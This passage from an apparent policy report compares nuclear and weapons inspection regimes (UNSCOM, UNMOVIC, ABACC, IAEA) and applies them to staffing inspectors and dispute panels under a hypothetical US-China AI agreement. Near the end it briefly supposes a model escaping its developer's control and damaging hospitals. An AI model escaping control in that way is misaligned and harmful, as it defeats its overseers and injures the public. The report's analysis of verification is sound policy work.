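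Butler denied that his inspectors were spies or had helped spies. American officials denied using UNSCOM to try to overthrow the Iraqi government, but conceded more as the weeks passed. Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness* quotes a *New York Times* report of 7 January in which officials said that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March the *Washington Post* reported that this had gone on for three years. According to CBS News, a White House spokesman answered that everything the United States had done was to help UNSCOM find hidden weapons, but he would not discuss whether the United States had hidden its activities from UNSCOM.

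American officials had admitted that intelligence staff served on the teams and that their government learned valuable information about Iraq as a by-product. It is less clear who at UNSCOM knew. Kelley writes that its New York office let some missile inspectors plant sensing devices unrelated to their mandate, whereas the *Post* reported that American agents worked without UNSCOM's knowledge. The purpose of the eavesdropping is also hard to determine, because the units that protected Saddam Hussein were also hiding weapons, so recordings of their conversations could help inspectors find documents or help pilots find targets.

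Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, later complained that after the United States took over the eavesdropping, only people with American security clearances could take part. If he was right, people needed one government's clearance to do part of an international inspectorate's work.

Secrets leaked to Iraq as well. Kelley recalls that some inspectors showed the Iraqis secret aerial photographs to speed up the work. In 1995 UNSCOM brought an Arabic interpreter to interview Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run weapons programmes before defecting to Jordan. Kamel told them to remove the interpreter, saying "He works for me!" The UN had few ways to vet its own employees. Hiring experts directly would not solve that problem and could make it worse, because governments usually vet the experts they lend.

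### UNMOVIC hires its own

Amorim's review advised the Council to use UN employees wherever possible. The Council agreed in Resolution 1284, which it adopted by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. UNMOVIC's staff, like the IAEA's, would be international civil servants, and they would come from as many parts of the world as possible.

The new chairman was Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA. His plan, published by the United Nations (2000), allowed experts lent free by governments only in special circumstances and with his approval. Governments could still supply intelligence, but only through Blix or one small office, and the flow would be "one-way only".

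By November 2002 UNMOVIC had about 300 inspectors on its roster. They came from 49 countries, according to Time, and each had at least five weeks of training that covered Iraqi culture as well as weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors* repeats press reports of 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. A British minister told parliament that the government knew of seven Britons working full-time for UNMOVIC, but that UNMOVIC did not have to tell the government whom it hired (Hansard 2002). A government will find it harder to give orders to its citizens on the inspection team if it isn't sure who they are.

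| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer of most experts | The government that lent them | The UN |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | At least five weeks for everyone |
| Share of Americans | 14% (Butler), about 20% (The Independent) or 32% (Aziz) | About 10% (The Independent) |
| Intelligence | Governments briefed inspectors and questioned them afterwards | Governments could supply it but were to get none back |
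| First inspections | Within weeks | Nearly three years after the Council created it |

It is hard to show that the new staffing made Iraq more willing to accept inspectors. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade, and the threat of war is a much better explanation for its change of mind. The claim that the spread of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda is plausible, but it comes from UNMOVIC's review of its own work.

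Being hired by the UN rather than lent by a government probably doesn't change how an expert sees a dispute. An American who served with the inspectors in 1995 told The Christian Science Monitor that the French and Russians tended to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt, while the Americans and British were more sceptical. A team of mixed nationalities at least includes both kinds of inspector.

UNMOVIC kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff and struggled to find enough missile engineers, munitions specialists and people who understood fermenters. But about two thirds of UNSCOM's professionals had already left by April 2000, before UNMOVIC had done much hiring. The long break in inspections probably contributed more to this loss of expertise than the rule against using staff lent by governments.

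The nuclear team still used national specialists for rare skills. In early 2003, experts from France and the US national laboratories searched Iraqi trading companies for evidence of nuclear purchases. A French-led group made two copies of each computer's hard drive and left one with the Iraqis under an IAEA seal. The group also calculated a digital fingerprint of the data, a code that would change if anyone altered a single bit. The records showed that aluminium tubes the United States had linked to centrifuges were for rockets. An AI panel could copy B's training logs the same way, so that B could prove any later tampering and A could be sure that B had not altered the logs.

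The inspectors also received less intelligence. Kelley writes that in 1991 the United States gave them accurate and highly valuable information. In 2002 it gave the nuclear team little, much of it ten years old, and only one other government provided substantial help. Kelley blames the Bush administration's dislike of international cooperation and the loss of experienced American analysts, and by 2002 there was not much left to discover. A one-way rule might still discourage governments from sharing, because they get nothing in return.

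The nuclear inspectors concluded in 2003 that Iraq had not restarted its programme, and a large American investigation after the invasion confirmed nearly all their findings. This did not show whether they could have found a well-hidden plant, as experts lent by governments had in 1991. These cases suggest that an AI panel could rely mostly on its own staff if it already knew which training run to examine. To search a country for a secret data centre, it would probably need help from national intelligence services, including the accuser's.

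### Evidence too dangerous to circulate

In November 2002 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything about its weapons programmes. On 7 December Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages and warned that publishing some of the technical details could be dangerous. The Council first decided that inspectors would remove sensitive material before any member saw the text. That weekend it reversed this decision and chose to give full copies to the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China, and an edited version to the ten elected members (*Few to See Full Iraqi Report*, Los Angeles Times).

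Those five are the Council's permanent members and the only states allowed nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The elected members had all joined the treaty as states without nuclear weapons, so the treaty restricted their access to weapons information, as Preston reported. The United States took the Council's only copy to Washington to duplicate it for the other four. UNMOVIC then edited the chemical and biological parts for the elected members, and the IAEA edited the nuclear part.

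The Council's elected members received about 3,000 pages of the declaration the day before Blix was due to give his first assessment, according to RFE/RL (2002). MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* quotes Norway's foreign minister objecting to being treated as a "second-class country". Syria's ambassador attended the Council's meeting on the declaration but did not take part, because he could not evaluate a text he had not seen in full (UN News 2002).

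The arrangement had two strengths. Inspectors edited the text, so no government could decide what the elected members read. And if one of the five governments with full copies had misrepresented the text, another could have corrected it, since the United States and Britain were moving towards a war that France, Russia and China opposed.

But the elected members could not tell whether the missing 9,000 pages were dangerous or just embarrassing to someone. People who already know a secret can also be careless with it. Kelley recounts that after the invasion, a US Army office put unedited parts of an earlier Iraqi declaration on its website, including sensitive information on bomb design, and the nuclear inspectors had to ask the United States to take it down.

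### One day with Libya's bomb drawings

A smaller case arose in December 2003, when Libya revealed that it had drawings and instructions for a nuclear bomb from Pakistan. Western intelligence services had not known about them. Someone had to read the drawings to find out how far Libya had got, but most IAEA inspectors came from states without nuclear weapons. Showing them the drawings would have spread knowledge that the agency was meant to contain.

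The IAEA sent two weapons engineers, Kelley and a Frenchman, whose governments had cleared them to see bomb designs. They had one day with the drawings. The IAEA had no secure way to store the drawings, so it then refused to keep them, though they remained its property. By late January 2004 they were under seal in Washington, where American experts would open them in the presence of UN officials, according to VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004).

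The two engineers could not confirm in public that the design was accurate. They reported that the drawings showed parts consistent with a nuclear weapon, but that the IAEA could not model whether it would work. More usefully, they listed the machine tools, explosives and other equipment that Libya would have needed to build it. They then visited about twenty facilities to look for items such as furnaces and machine tools, which anyone could check for without knowing how the bomb worked. They concluded that Libya's claim not to have started building a weapon was largely true.

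### Who already knows?

In both cases, those handling the evidence showed dangerous material only to people who already had that kind of knowledge. This rule was fairly easy to apply to nuclear weapons, because everyone knew which states had them and the basic physics was the same everywhere. A French or American engineer would learn little of use from a simple Pakistani design.

The rule is harder to apply to B's disputed model. Suppose the transcript of a capability test shows the model breaking into computer networks by ten methods. A's experts can read it safely if they already know all ten, but if they know only seven, they will learn three new ways to attack. Two states with equally skilled hackers may know quite different software flaws, so the panel would have to ask what A knows about each method, and whoever compared A's list with B's would learn what was on both.

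A would also have to show that it had the knowledge, which could be awkward. Weapons engineers from the five permanent members can openly admit their expertise. But the hypothetical AI agreement binds A as well as B, so if A's experts knew exactly how a model tuned for cyberattack behaved, B would reasonably ask how they had found out. They might have learned it before the agreement or while defending their own networks, but A could also be accused of breaking the agreement.

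If B is well ahead of A, the rule excludes A, the accuser. It would usually exclude neutral members too, since few other states would have the relevant knowledge. Only B's own people could then read the transcript, and A would have no reason to believe them. The Council's rule in 2002 worked better because it left five readers who disagreed with one another.

The rule works less well for the other evidence. B's training logs are not especially dangerous, but only the developer's staff know the methods they record, so the rule would exclude every outsider. The rule would let B's officials see the intercepted message because they know what they wrote, but that would reveal that A was listening, which is what A needs to hide.

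So the rule suits dangerous technical material when both sides know roughly the same things. In that case, A and B could each send one cleared expert to read the transcript, much as France and the United States supplied the readers in Libya. The two could agree on a list of the chips, data and tools B would have needed, and neutral inspectors could look for them. The panel could also test the model on practice networks with flaws its own engineers had invented, so that the transcript would not expose weaknesses in real software. The transcript might still reveal useful methods of attack, and the model would have to stay on B's premises.

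An instrument might be able to check evidence that neutral inspectors cannot safely see. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways for the agency to check material from nuclear weapons without learning the weapons' designs. They developed "information barriers", equipment that would give inspectors a result but hide the measurements behind it. They declared the project a success in 2002 but never put it into use.

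## Argentina and Brazil: inspectors from the other country

Since 1992, Argentine and Brazilian engineers have inspected nuclear plants in each other's countries. Before that, both countries had built plants that no international inspector could enter, and each doubted that the other's nuclear programme was peaceful (Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge). The engineers report to a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), and the IAEA inspects alongside them. American and Soviet inspectors also visited each other's sites, but they reported to their own governments.

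### Engineers with other jobs

Argentina and Brazil created ABACC in a treaty of July 1991, in which they promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), a commission of four, two from each country, governs the agency, and its secretariat in Rio de Janeiro has six Argentines and six Brazilians. The secretariat's two top officials swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year.

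Each government nominates inspectors and the commission appoints them. In 2024 the list had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines. They have jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC's secretariat calls them in for particular missions, always in the other country.

That year it called in 28 of the Argentines and 27 of the Brazilians. The Argentines spent 387 inspector-days in Brazil, or about 14 days each, and the Brazilians spent 156 in Argentina, or about 6 each. The total in Brazil was unusually high because one of its power stations was moving used fuel into dry storage, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously from April to September.

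ABACC argues that people who work in the industry make better inspectors. Someone who runs a fuel plant at home knows what another plant's records should look like. Such people are certainly easier to find, and the agency does not have to match an industry salary all year or keep their skills up to date. An AI inspectorate that could not afford to employ a leading engineer full time might be able to borrow one for two weeks a year.

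But that engineer would then go back to a competitor, which is what State B's developer fears most in the invented dispute. The risk is smaller in nuclear inspections, because an inspector can count and weigh uranium without learning much about how the plant processes it. An engineer who reads training logs sees how the developer trains its model.

The Argentine and Brazilian system also uses national loyalty. A Brazilian inspector has no patriotic reason to overlook uranium missing from an Argentine plant, though he might be tempted to exaggerate a discrepancy. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, inspectors write their reports in Rio. The secretariat then evaluates the results and sends its assessment to the inspected country's nuclear authority. Half the secretariat comes from that country, so an unfair report would have to get past some of its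 citizens first.

The secretariat must tell the commission immediately if it finds a discrepancy in either country's records. If the commission's two Argentines and two Brazilians then disagreed about what the discrepancy meant, ABACC would have no neutral member to break the tie.

### What the IAEA adds

The IAEA partly fills that gap. In December 1991 it signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the two governments. The agreement took effect in March 1994. According to NTI's summary of the rules, the two agencies should work together where they can, avoid duplicating each other's inspections and protect technological secrets, but draw their conclusions independently. Their inspectors often visit plants together and share equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024. If a country broke the rules, the IAEA would refer the case to the UN Security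 Council.

The second inspectorate is also useful to other countries, because without it two governments that both disliked outside scrutiny could agree to inspect each other leniently without anyone else knowing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states control nuclear exports, was apparently satisfied that this was not happening, since in 2011 it recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

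Other states would have the same worry if the United States and China policed an AI agreement by inspecting only each other. No AI counterpart of the IAEA exists to join the inspections.

### The screens at Resende

In early 2004, IAEA inspectors visited a uranium enrichment plant that Brazil was building at Resende, west of Rio, and found parts of it hidden. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil claimed that its centrifuges were up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier designs and that competitors could steal the technology if inspectors saw the machines. State B's developer objects to inspection of its chips for nearly the same reason.

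Brazil offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, as well as the area around it. According to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005), the IAEA asked to see more of the centrifuges to be sure nobody was diverting material to weapons.

Measuring uranium can replace much of the looking because a centrifuge neither creates nor destroys it. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. An enrichment plant sorts it into a small amount with more uranium-235 and a large amount with less. With invented figures, a year's work might look like this:

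| | Uranium | Uranium-235 in it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium going in | 10,000 kg | 70 kg |
| Enriched uranium coming out (4 percent) | 1,000 kg | 40 kg |
| Depleted uranium coming out | 9,000 kg | 30 kg |

If inspectors found only 20 kg of uranium-235 in the depleted uranium, 10 kg would be missing and the operator would have to explain where it went. The inspectors could do this sum without knowing anything about the centrifuges, including their efficiency.

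The method has two weaknesses. Measurements are never exact, and a 1 percent error that hides 0.7 kg in this small plant would hide 70 kg in one a hundred times larger, which is enough uranium-235 for more than one bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* warned that the amount of unaccounted-for material at Resende could be considerable. An operator could also bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it and take it out by a hidden route, and the declared figures would still balance.

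Inspectors can detect the second trick from the pipework, which shows where uranium enters and leaves and how the centrifuges are connected. This layout affects how highly the plant can enrich uranium. The pipes reveal much less about what makes each centrifuge efficient.

Brazil followed that division in the compromise it announced on 18 October 2004, which let inspectors see the pipes and valves while panels hid the other components. The Arms Control Association reported that Odair Dias Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, said the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access". Three inspectors came the next day. According to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004), they had accepted the restrictions for that visit and would check whether these impeded their work. An AI inspectorate could likewise try a developer's proposed screens on one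 training run before agreeing to them permanently.

A team returned in November to verify the plant's design, and Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement by the end of the year, but the details took longer. In August 2005, a group of Argentine and Brazilian experts reviewed the inspection plan at the request of ABACC's commission. They thought it sound, but suggested having the surveillance equipment transmit a signal showing that it was working normally, so that inspectors could respond faster to a failure. The plan received final approval in March 2006, and inspectors from both agencies made their first unannounced visit that November.

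Brazil was hiding something, but delay hurt it because it wanted the inspection rules settled before it began enriching uranium. That gave it a reason to compromise. In the hypothetical dispute, delay would help State B, which has already trained its model and can use it while the argument continues.

The Wisconsin Project suspected that Brazil was hiding where its centrifuge design had come from, rather than protecting a trade secret. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge company. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and there was evidence that he and other experts had been helping Brazil. Even if the suspicion was right, it did not mean that uranium was missing. State B might likewise plead trade secrecy to hide that its developer had copied a competitor's methods. If the panel had to decide only whether B had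 kept to the computing limit, it could leave that theft for others to investigate.

The uranium balance itself is harder to copy, because a panel cannot tell from a model's weights how many operations produced them. Brazil could hide its centrifuges' efficiency because inspectors did not need that figure to calculate the balance, but any estimate of B's operations depends on the efficiency its developer wants to hide. A cap on chips and running time would avoid that problem, and monitors at the gate could check it.

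### Why the arrangement lasted

Argentine and Brazilian nuclear officials had dealt with one another for years before ABACC existed. Dunlap, in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, finds that they were already making progress towards technical cooperation in the 1970s, which historians usually treat as a bitter period between the two countries. The governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and their presidents issued the first of several joint declarations on nuclear policy in 1985.

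The first visits were to enrichment plants, the sites each country had most reason to worry about because enrichment can also produce material for a bomb. A Brazilian delegation toured Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and an Argentine delegation toured Brazil's at Aramar in 1988. In November 1990 the presidents agreed on a common system for accounting for nuclear material and on reciprocal inspections, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International's *Agreement on Cooperation for the Development and Application of the Peaceful Uses*. When the two countries signed the treaty eight months later, they had already tried or at least negotiated most of what it required.

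Both countries also have enrichment plants, fuel factories and power reactors to inspect, so each could supply about fifty qualified people and knew that its own plants would suffer if its inspectors abused their access. The United States and China could both supply AI engineers, but a state with only a few would struggle to staff its half of an agency like ABACC.

Regular contact probably also helped. ABACC's inspectors have carried out missions almost daily, according to ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*, and the secretariat's Argentines and Brazilians work together all year, so they have plenty of chances to correct a wrong number in an accounting report before it becomes a diplomatic complaint. ABACC itself attributes its credibility to both governments' steady political commitment, money and technical support, and to its independence in carrying out inspections.

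### Whether trust came first

This history supports the sceptical view that Argentina and Brazil made peace first and then set up an agency to confirm it. ABACC (2025) told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that its creation "reflects the development of mutual trust". Luers, in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*, also places ABACC's creation after the two countries had moved from rivalry to cooperation and from military rule to democracy. If trust did come first, State A and State B could copy all of ABACC's staffing rules and still not trust each other.

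Pereira (2017) gives the institutions more credit. In this account, military officers began the talks around 1979 despite mutual mistrust. Civilians gradually took over after 1983, but Brazil's parallel nuclear programme, run outside international safeguards, remained an obstacle. The remaining mistrust ended only between 1988 and 1991, when civilian leaders made the cooperation permanent by building institutions for it. ABACC can't have done much to end that mistrust, because it made its first inspections in 1992. The earlier visits and agreements are more likely to have helped.

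The visits of 1987 and 1988 probably both depended on trust and added to it. Each government had to trust the other enough to open one plant, and what its engineers saw at the other's plant made the next step less frightening. Nobody can say how relations would have developed without the visits. American and Soviet inspections show that rivals can inspect each other without much trust, but those inspections stopped when relations became bad enough.

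There is better evidence that cross-inspection can continue through a political quarrel. In 2024, Presidents Javier Milei of Argentina and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil were openly on bad terms, yet ABACC completed every inspection it had planned. Their feud was much less serious than an arms race, however. ABACC also found no evidence of a breach that year, and there is no publicly known case in which it has had to rule that one country was cheating the other.

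Argentina and Brazil's approach in the 1980s may therefore be a better model for State A and State B than the agency that grew out of it. State A and State B could start by letting each other's engineers tour a few data centres before signing anything, and the first visitors would not need to read any logs.

### ABACC in 2026

In 2025, ABACC had 98 inspectors, supervised 75 facilities and carried out 119 inspections, according to its website. In December of that year, six ABACC and six IAEA inspectors trained together in how to inspect Brazil's enrichment plants, and did part of the course at Resende (ABACC, 2025). Ten new Argentine inspectors took ABACC's introductory course in Buenos Aires in October 2026.

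Other rivals have shown interest in the model. In September 2026, an ABACC official described it at UN talks on ridding the Middle East of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (ABACC, 2026). States there would start with far less trust than Argentina and Brazil had in 1991, so a similar agency in the region would be a much harder test of whether cross-inspection can create trust.

ABACC's next problem is how to inspect the nuclear-powered submarine that Brazil plans to build. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that the submarine will make ABACC more important, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Quadripartite Agreement allows a country to use nuclear material to power a submarine, but the country must inform ABACC and make clear that the use does not conflict with its other commitments. ABACC's Argentine inspectors will want to know that the fuel is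 still in the reactor, but Brazil's navy will not want to tell them where the submarine is.

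## Proposals for staffing inspections and panels under an AI agreement

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI, so neither has had to choose inspectors or panel members. But they have started talking, and several research groups have drafted arrangements for an agreement that might follow. The drafts give more detail on who would inspect data centres than on who would settle disputes over the findings.

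### What governments have set up so far

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited the United States later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

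On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help a panel, because governments that already test models in the same way have less to argue about when a test goes badly. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

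Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not mention staff for the channel, and neither government seems to have named any since. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A panel checking the pledge would need to see how each country's armed forces make decisions, which neither government is likely to allow.

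Even choosing delegates for talks has caused trouble. At a meeting in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the meeting's lack of progress and want each delegation to include both. That may be difficult because, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people in both governments who know most about evaluating models often lack authority, and those with authority lack the knowledge. A panel that only reports findings could be staffed by evaluation experts who lack authority, as long as officials with authority had agreed beforehand to accept them.

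The United Nations already has an expert body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel assesses scientific evidence about AI in general and does not judge disputes. The General Assembly resolution that created it in August 2025 gives it 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and allows no more than two to share a nationality or an affiliation.

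Americans and Chinese can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats between them. The same cap would be too loose for a dispute panel of three, where two Americans would be a majority. The limit on affiliations is still worth copying because it applies to companies as well as countries.

### A draft treaty with two inspectors at every large training run

The most detailed staffing rules are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit 300 times lower than the one State A and State B accepted in the invented dispute.

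Before starting any run above 10²² operations, a state would have to report it and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. One or more inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to visit the site, anywhere in the world, and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from either country could refuse the run or demand changes. Nobody could remove data or storage devices from the site.

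The threshold is low enough to create a lot of work. Sixteen of the chips in the invented dispute, running at 40 percent of top speed, would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days. If developers worldwide started 1,000 such runs a year, and each run took one American and one Chinese inspector a week, the two countries would each need 25 inspectors working 40 weeks a year. Both could find that many engineers, but a country such as France would have no inspector of its own, even for a run in Paris.

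The draft also provides for other national staff. American and Chinese auditors could work inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories, and officials from the two countries could interview researchers who had worked on banned topics. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the researcher from bullying by foreign officials, but a researcher who wanted to report a secret project would have to do so in front of the government hiding it.

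### Where the accused can block

A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement and act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either council member could veto its decisions.

Suppose State A and State B are the two council members, and A notifies B of its suspicion. B must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If A is not satisfied, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection, and once the council approves, B must open the site within 24 hours. This is much faster than the six years the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute took, but B has to agree at nearly every step.

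| Step | Who must agree | Result if someone refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors | No training run |
| Holding a challenge inspection | Every council member | No inspection |
| Choosing the inspection team | The accuser and the accused | No team |
| Finding a breach | Every council member | No finding |

The first veto in the table restrains the state that wants to train a model, while the other three protect the state under suspicion. The last veto exists only if the draft's consensus rule covers findings, which seems the natural reading. Adding members to the council would not help A, because each new member would also have a veto.

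The rule on teams is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors and B might have accepted them years earlier. But the draft does not set a minimum length for the lists or stop a state from withdrawing its approval, as Iran did with experienced nuclear inspectors.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If a council of two adopted this rule, nobody could vote, so every request would succeed and B would lose its most important veto. A could then harass B with requests, but the draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

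The draft gives A two ways around a veto. A can investigate with its own intelligence services. If it has credible evidence that B is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, it can also take "Protective Actions", which range up to sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so A would not have to prove B's intentions.

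The threat of an attack gives B a reason to admit inspectors, but it also means that A might bomb a data centre because of an intercepted message that no outsider has examined. Neutral members are most needed at that point. The draft does not provide for any, though the inspection team could include them if both states approved.

The draft's secrecy rules are also inconsistent. Inspectors on a challenge inspection should pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, yet the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, including inspection results, unfiltered. An inspector who wants to protect B's training methods would therefore have to leave them out of the notes, because anything that reached the technical body would also go to A.

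### Whole-lab inspection

Another proposal would give up on protecting most company secrets. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the chips were used. They could also use AI tools to search the records. Their access would be read-only, so they could not change any files.

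This would make cheating much harder than occasional visits would. An inspector who watches a training run as it happens can worry less that someone doctored the logs later. In the invented dispute, A's inspectors would probably have known for months how many chips B was using and at what share of their top speed.

B's developer would object that its most valuable methods had been given to A. AI Frontiers argues that those methods leak anyway. Engineers change jobs and publish papers, companies share discoveries widely on internal message boards, and foreign spies can bribe staff or break into networks. On this view, if a state tried to race ahead, its rival would soon catch up by theft, so the state would lose little by giving its rival access.

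This argument is partly right, but it overstates how easy theft is and how much it yields. A spy risks arrest and can take only what is within reach, often without knowing which files matter. An inspector could ask the engineer who wrote the code to explain it. A company can also spend money on keeping spies out, but it can't do much to stop inspectors from learning once it has admitted them.

The current gap between the United States and China also suggests that some AI methods stay secret. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. Part of that lead comes from better chips, so it is only weak evidence about secrecy. Still, the gap would probably be smaller if methods spread as freely as AI Frontiers suggests.

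By a rough calculation, the secrets might be worth as much as a large purchase of chips. According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, so six months of progress reduces it by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of three. If State A had 100,000 chips and was six months behind State B in methods, learning B's methods would help it as much as buying another 73,000 chips. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department took new steps to keep advanced chips from China, AsiaOne reported. A government that guards chips this closely is unlikely to consider it a small loss if a rival learns methods of equivalent value.

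The loss would also be uneven, because the state with better methods has more to give away. While both states kept to a slowdown, neither could fully use what it had learned, and each state's inspectors could watch for the other trying to do so. But if the agreement collapsed after three years, the state that had been behind would resume the race with everything its inspectors remembered about its rival's methods.

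Read-only access also protects less than it might seem to. Anyone who can read a file on their own computer can usually copy it, or at least photograph the screen. The company could require inspectors to use its terminals on its premises, much as the IAEA examines some states' most sensitive design documents on those states' premises. A bigger worry is that an account that can read everything would show a thief where the company keeps its model weights and which systems protect them. Other countries' hackers would therefore want the inspectors' passwords, even if the inspectors were honest.

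AI Frontiers compares its plan to the Cold War inspections in which Russians and Americans counted warheads. Those inspectors could measure a missile's exterior but could not read its designers' correspondence. A better comparison might be the American weapons specialists who seized documents and questioned scientists in Iraq in 1991, though Iraq had lost a war and could not refuse.

Like the Cold War treaties, the plan also leaves disputes unresolved. A's inspectors would tell A that B had broken the limit, B would deny it, and neither government would have to believe the other. Whole-lab inspection would make it easier for a neutral panel to decide the matter, because A's inspectors could tell the panel which records to read, but the commentary proposes no such panel. It says that if either country revoked access, the other could respond by slowing that country's AI development through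 export controls or sabotage.

### Reviewing an incident together

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has a more modest proposal that would fit the talks now under way. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an early version by Elmgren and Koh, dealt only with sending warnings. China did not answer calls on the existing hotline after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, and the military telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. The paper therefore proposed that civilians with technical knowledge staff a new channel and keep it in regular use between emergencies.

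One proposal is for the State Department to lead the American team, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests leading companies' models. The Chinese foreign ministry could lead its country's team with help from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Each team would then have someone with authority and someone with technical knowledge.

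In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue, with joint consultation and review after an incident. The dialogue would have a coordinating group and subgroups that include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. It would follow the format of an existing agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea.

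Company representatives would be useful in a review because they know what their systems recorded, but they would also have a stake in the outcome. If a model escaped its developer's control and damaged hospitals in both countries, the developer's representative would have reason to blame the hospitals' security. The representative could testify as a witness, but only the technical officials would write the report.

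Without neutral members, such a review would resemble the Standing Consultative Commission, which cleared up several misunderstandings about missiles but could not settle the radar dispute. The review would probably work best after accidents and thefts that neither government wanted. Elmgren and Koh explicitly excluded blame, intelligence and hostile acts by states from their channel. State A's accusation against State B involves all three, so it would need a different channel.

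### What the Uppsala figures can support

Two teams in an online research sprint in April 2026 used Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements to ask who should inspect AI. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts the same 99 inspection mechanisms as Andersson Sundén and colleagues, though in 31 agreements instead of 33. Neither explains the difference, but it hardly affects the results because both teams calculate their percentages from the number of mechanisms.

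Party-on-party inspection accounted for 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, or 95 percent. In agreements among many parties, 53 percent of mechanisms were party-on-party, 26 percent used a body created by the treaty, and 21 percent used an outside organisation. Institutions were responsible for only 21 percent of all mechanisms, but they carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which were used when one state suspected another of a violation.

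Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters in hostile situations. That is plausible, since an accused state has more reason to distrust its accuser's inspectors than an organisation's. But the database records what treaties provide for, which can differ from what happened afterwards. For example, it counts the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections as a mechanism, even though no state requested one in 25 years.

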